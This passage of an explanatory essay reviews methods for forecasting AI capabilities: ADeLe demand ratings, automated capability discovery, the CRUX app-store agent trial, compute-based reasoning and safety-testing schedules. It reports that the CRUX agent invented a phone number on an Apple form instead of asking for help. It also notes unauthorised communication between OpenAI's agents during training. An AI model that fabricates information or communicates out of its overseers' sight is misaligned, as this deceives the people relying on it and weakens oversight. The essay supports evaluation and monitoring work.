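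The researchers trained a simple statistical program for each of 15 models to predict whether the model would answer a given question correctly. The program used the question's demand ratings and a measure of how easily someone could guess the answer. The researchers scored it by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. They compared the program with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text.

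| Questions to predict | All 15 models, from demand ratings | All 15 models, from question text | OpenAI's o1, from demand ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Predictions based on the demand ratings held up better on unfamiliar benchmarks than predictions based on the text. The predicted chances of success were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unfamiliar benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's ranking score of 0.882, which comes from familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions.

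The drop for o1, the strongest model in the study, is the most worrying result for a forecaster. Zhou and colleagues attribute it partly to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still solved many of those rated 5. Today's best models are much stronger than o1, so the same questions would be even worse at separating their successes from their failures. The scales have no upper limit in principle, but people still have to write harder questions, as with any other benchmark.

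ADeLe also works well only if its 18 demands include whatever determines success on the new task. The demands describe what a task requires, so they might help predict whether an agent *could* break into another company's systems, but not whether it would choose to. A new model has to answer the rated questions before anyone can predict its performance. After that, prediction takes little computation, since training the program took four seconds on an ordinary computer processor. If progress speeds up, developers can quickly get a broad picture of a finished model, but they can't use ADeLe to forecast a model's abilities before it exists.

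### Searching for abilities

ADeLe needs someone to supply the task. *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) instead uses a language model, called the scientist, to write tasks. The scientist looks at a sample of the tasks found so far and writes a new one as a computer program, with instructions and a way of scoring the answer. It discards tasks too similar to earlier ones, gives the rest to the model under study, and adds the results to the collection.

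After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, the collection held 1,330 new kinds of task. GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Creating a task cost about $0.10. Human reviewers judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, though it was slightly too generous and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

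About 20% of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end, so the search was far from complete. Ordinary users aren't trying to find new tasks as the scientist was, so that figure isn't a Good–Turing estimate for ordinary use. The results also depended on the scientist. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist, it produced 2,873 new kinds of task for the same subject, many of them more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echoes. An ability that neither scientist thinks of testing goes undetected, and one that the scientist can't judge may get the wrong score. The experiment also covered only single exchanges in text, so it could not have tested tasks that take an agent days.

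*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on longer tasks in real settings. The researchers give an agent one such task, help it past obstacles unrelated to the ability they want to study, and then read the records closely. For the first run, they asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in how the agent handled the certificates, forms and review process than in its programming.

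The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and the fifth came when the agent lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, the agent found a way to cut the cost of checking from $35 to $3 an hour.

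The records also showed problems that a passing result alone would have hidden. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for help. The app had a sound switch that did nothing. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

One success shows that an agent can do a task, but not how reliably, since even an agent that succeeds only 5% of the time can pass a single trial. The researchers accept this limitation, and argue that what an agent can do under favourable conditions today may soon become widespread. The S-curve used earlier for time horizons gives a rough estimate of how much warning an early success provides. With a slope of 0.6, an agent that succeeds 20% of the time needs 4.6 doublings of its horizon to succeed 80% of the time. That takes about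 17 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and about eight if progress becomes twice as fast. However, one trial is not enough to tell whether the agent's success rate is 20% or already 80%.

### Reasoning from the difficulty of a task

All the methods so far require a system that people can test. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, a newsletter article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that forecasters should also reason about tasks no system can yet do, starting from the resources the human brain needs for them. He accepts that extending a trend often works better once AI systems have some skill at a task. Before that point there is no useful trend, and forecasters tend to assume that future systems will be better versions of present ones.

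Erdil gives several examples of that mistake. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks where programmers could specify every step in advance, but language models later learned many tasks without anyone writing down the steps. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which included neither programming nor mathematics. More recently, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Erdil objects that this estimate counts only the tasks that current systems can affect, and not those that future systems will learn.

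Erdil's alternative begins with an estimate that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or 10^24 over the roughly one billion seconds a person has lived by age 30. AI developers passed this amount of training computation around 2023. Since their systems still couldn't match people at everything, he concludes that the systems' learning methods were worse than the brain's, and he asks how much computation it would take to find better ones.

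Erdil sets the upper limit at 10^45 operations, based on the most computation that evolution could have used. He estimates that people had already used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations on AI. Starting from 10^30 leaves 15 tenfold steps to the limit. If the required amount is equally likely to lie in any of these steps, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the 15 steps and have a 20% chance of reaching it. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance should be significantly higher because developers can also make up for weaker methods with more computation.

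The result depends heavily on the upper limit, which is extremely uncertain. If the limit were 10^40, the result would be 30% before halving. A recent burst of progress hardly changes the result, because the calculation is based on computation, not test scores. Even ten times more computation than expected would add only about seven percentage points.

The article covers the failures of extrapolation in much more detail than the record of its own method. Its most famous example, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, can't be judged yet. AI systems have reached the brain's estimated training computation without reaching human level, so a forecast based on that number alone would have failed. Erdil's prediction about the order of progress has done better. He expected AI to match people at scientific reasoning before perception and movement, which evolution has had far longer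 to refine. Since then, AI has advanced rapidly in research mathematics, while METR's estimates for self-driving and making coffee show much less progress.

Unlike the others, this approach can identify an ability years before any system has it. It assumes that the brain is a fair guide to what is hard for a machine, and it gives no date precise enough to decide when a particular safeguard should be ready.

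### Testing on a schedule

A developer can also decide in advance when to test and how to respond to each result, instead of predicting particular abilities. Frontier safety frameworks depend on this approach. They work only if testing begins while models are well below the dangerous level and is frequent enough to detect a model's progress before it reaches that level.

Suppose a company starts preparing its protections when a model's time horizon reaches a quarter of the level it considers dangerous. The horizon must then double twice more to become dangerous. In the worst case, the model passes the warning level just after a test, and nobody notices until the next one. The shortest possible warning is:

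Warning = 2 × doubling time − time between tests

| When the company tests | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | 8 months' warning | 1.2 months' warning | 2.4 months too late |
| Every 3 months | 11 months' warning | 4.2 months' warning | 0.6 months' warning |
| Every month | 13 months' warning | 6.2 months' warning | 2.6 months' warning |

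If the protections take four months to prepare, testing every three months is just enough at the 3.6-month rate, but even monthly tests are too slow if progress then becomes twice as fast. The company would have to start preparing at a lower level, prepare some protections in advance, or hold the model back until they are ready.

Companies could instead schedule tests by the amount of training computation. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, a test after every fourfold increase would come about every ten months. This works if computation drives progress. But METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so this schedule would not have made tests more frequent when they were most needed.

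Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed limits tied to loss, which would respond to some of the improvements that a count of computation misses. Suppose developers agreed to stop for new tests whenever loss on a fixed text fell by 0.02. By the two rates that METR fitted to OpenAI's losses, they would have stopped about every 11 months before February 2026 and every six or seven weeks afterwards. Nobody would need to know in advance which abilities a given loss brings. The rule would still miss progress from post-training and better harnesses, so developers would need a calendar limit as well. They would also have to agree on a common text and way of measuring loss.

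Testing more often doesn't help if every test uses the same questions. OpenAI could have seen unauthorised communication between its agents increase during training, but only if someone had looked for it. A developer could combine scheduled testing with the methods above by reading 1,000 new transcripts at each stage of training and counting the kinds of behaviour that appear exactly once. If the count rose from 30 to 80, the chance of finding a new kind of behaviour in the next transcript would rise from about 3% to 8%. The developer still wouldn't know what the new behaviour was, but would have a reason to pause training and look for it.
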